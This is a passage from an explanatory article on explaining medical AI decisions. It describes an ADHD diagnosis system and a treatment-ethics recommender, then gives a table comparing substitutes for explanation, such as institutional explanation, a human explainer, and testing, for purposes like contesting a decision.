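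A third system helps diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults in the United Kingdom, where people have waited one to three years for a diagnosis. It combines a machine learning model with rules drawn from national guidelines and from interviews with an experienced clinician. If the model and the rules give different answers, or the rules give no clear answer, a senior psychiatrist sees the patient. Junior clinicians or specialist nurses handle the clear cases.

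This resembles the insurance example, except that the insurer's system can only approve claims, while the ADHD system can also recommend a negative diagnosis. A patient may want to contest that diagnosis, and the rules help her by showing, for example, that her interview score was below the threshold. Dividing the work between people and AI would not be enough here without an explanation of the result.

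The fourth system recommends whether to start, continue or stop treatment in ethically difficult cases. It agreed with ethics experts in 75 percent of test cases. It also shows how much weight it gave to considerations such as autonomy and the patient's best interests, so patients could see whether its priorities resemble their own. But Hildt points out that staff would probably need a detailed and empathetic conversation to find out what to enter about the patient's values, and that they wouldn't need the system afterward.

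### Which substitutes are good enough?

The table compares three substitutes for explaining the system. The second includes doctors and nurses who explain a treatment and officials who explain a decision.

| Purpose | Institutional explanation | A person who can explain the decision or treatment | Testing and public review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning a recommendation | Falls short: it describes general weaknesses, not what happened in this case | Suffices if the system only suggests tests; falls short if it recommends a dose for reasons nobody knows | Falls short: a good average doesn't show which cases are wrong |
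| Contesting a decision | Suffices for objecting to the system's use; falls short for an error in one file | Suffices if that person made the decision and can change it | Falls short for an error in one file, but can catch errors that affect many people |
| Emotional preparation | Falls short: it is about the system, not the treatment | Suffices if there is enough time to talk | Falls short: it can supply figures on side effects, but not help in coping with them |
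| Checking values | Suffices for priorities the designers chose and disclosed; may miss those the system learned from data | Suffices if the doctor knows the likely results of each option and asks what matters to the patient | Falls short: tests can reveal a system's priorities, but not whether a patient shares them |
| Working well together | Falls short: people adjust too little to stated accuracy | Can suffice if the person and the system have separate tasks | Falls short: it can measure joint performance, but doesn't improve it by itself |
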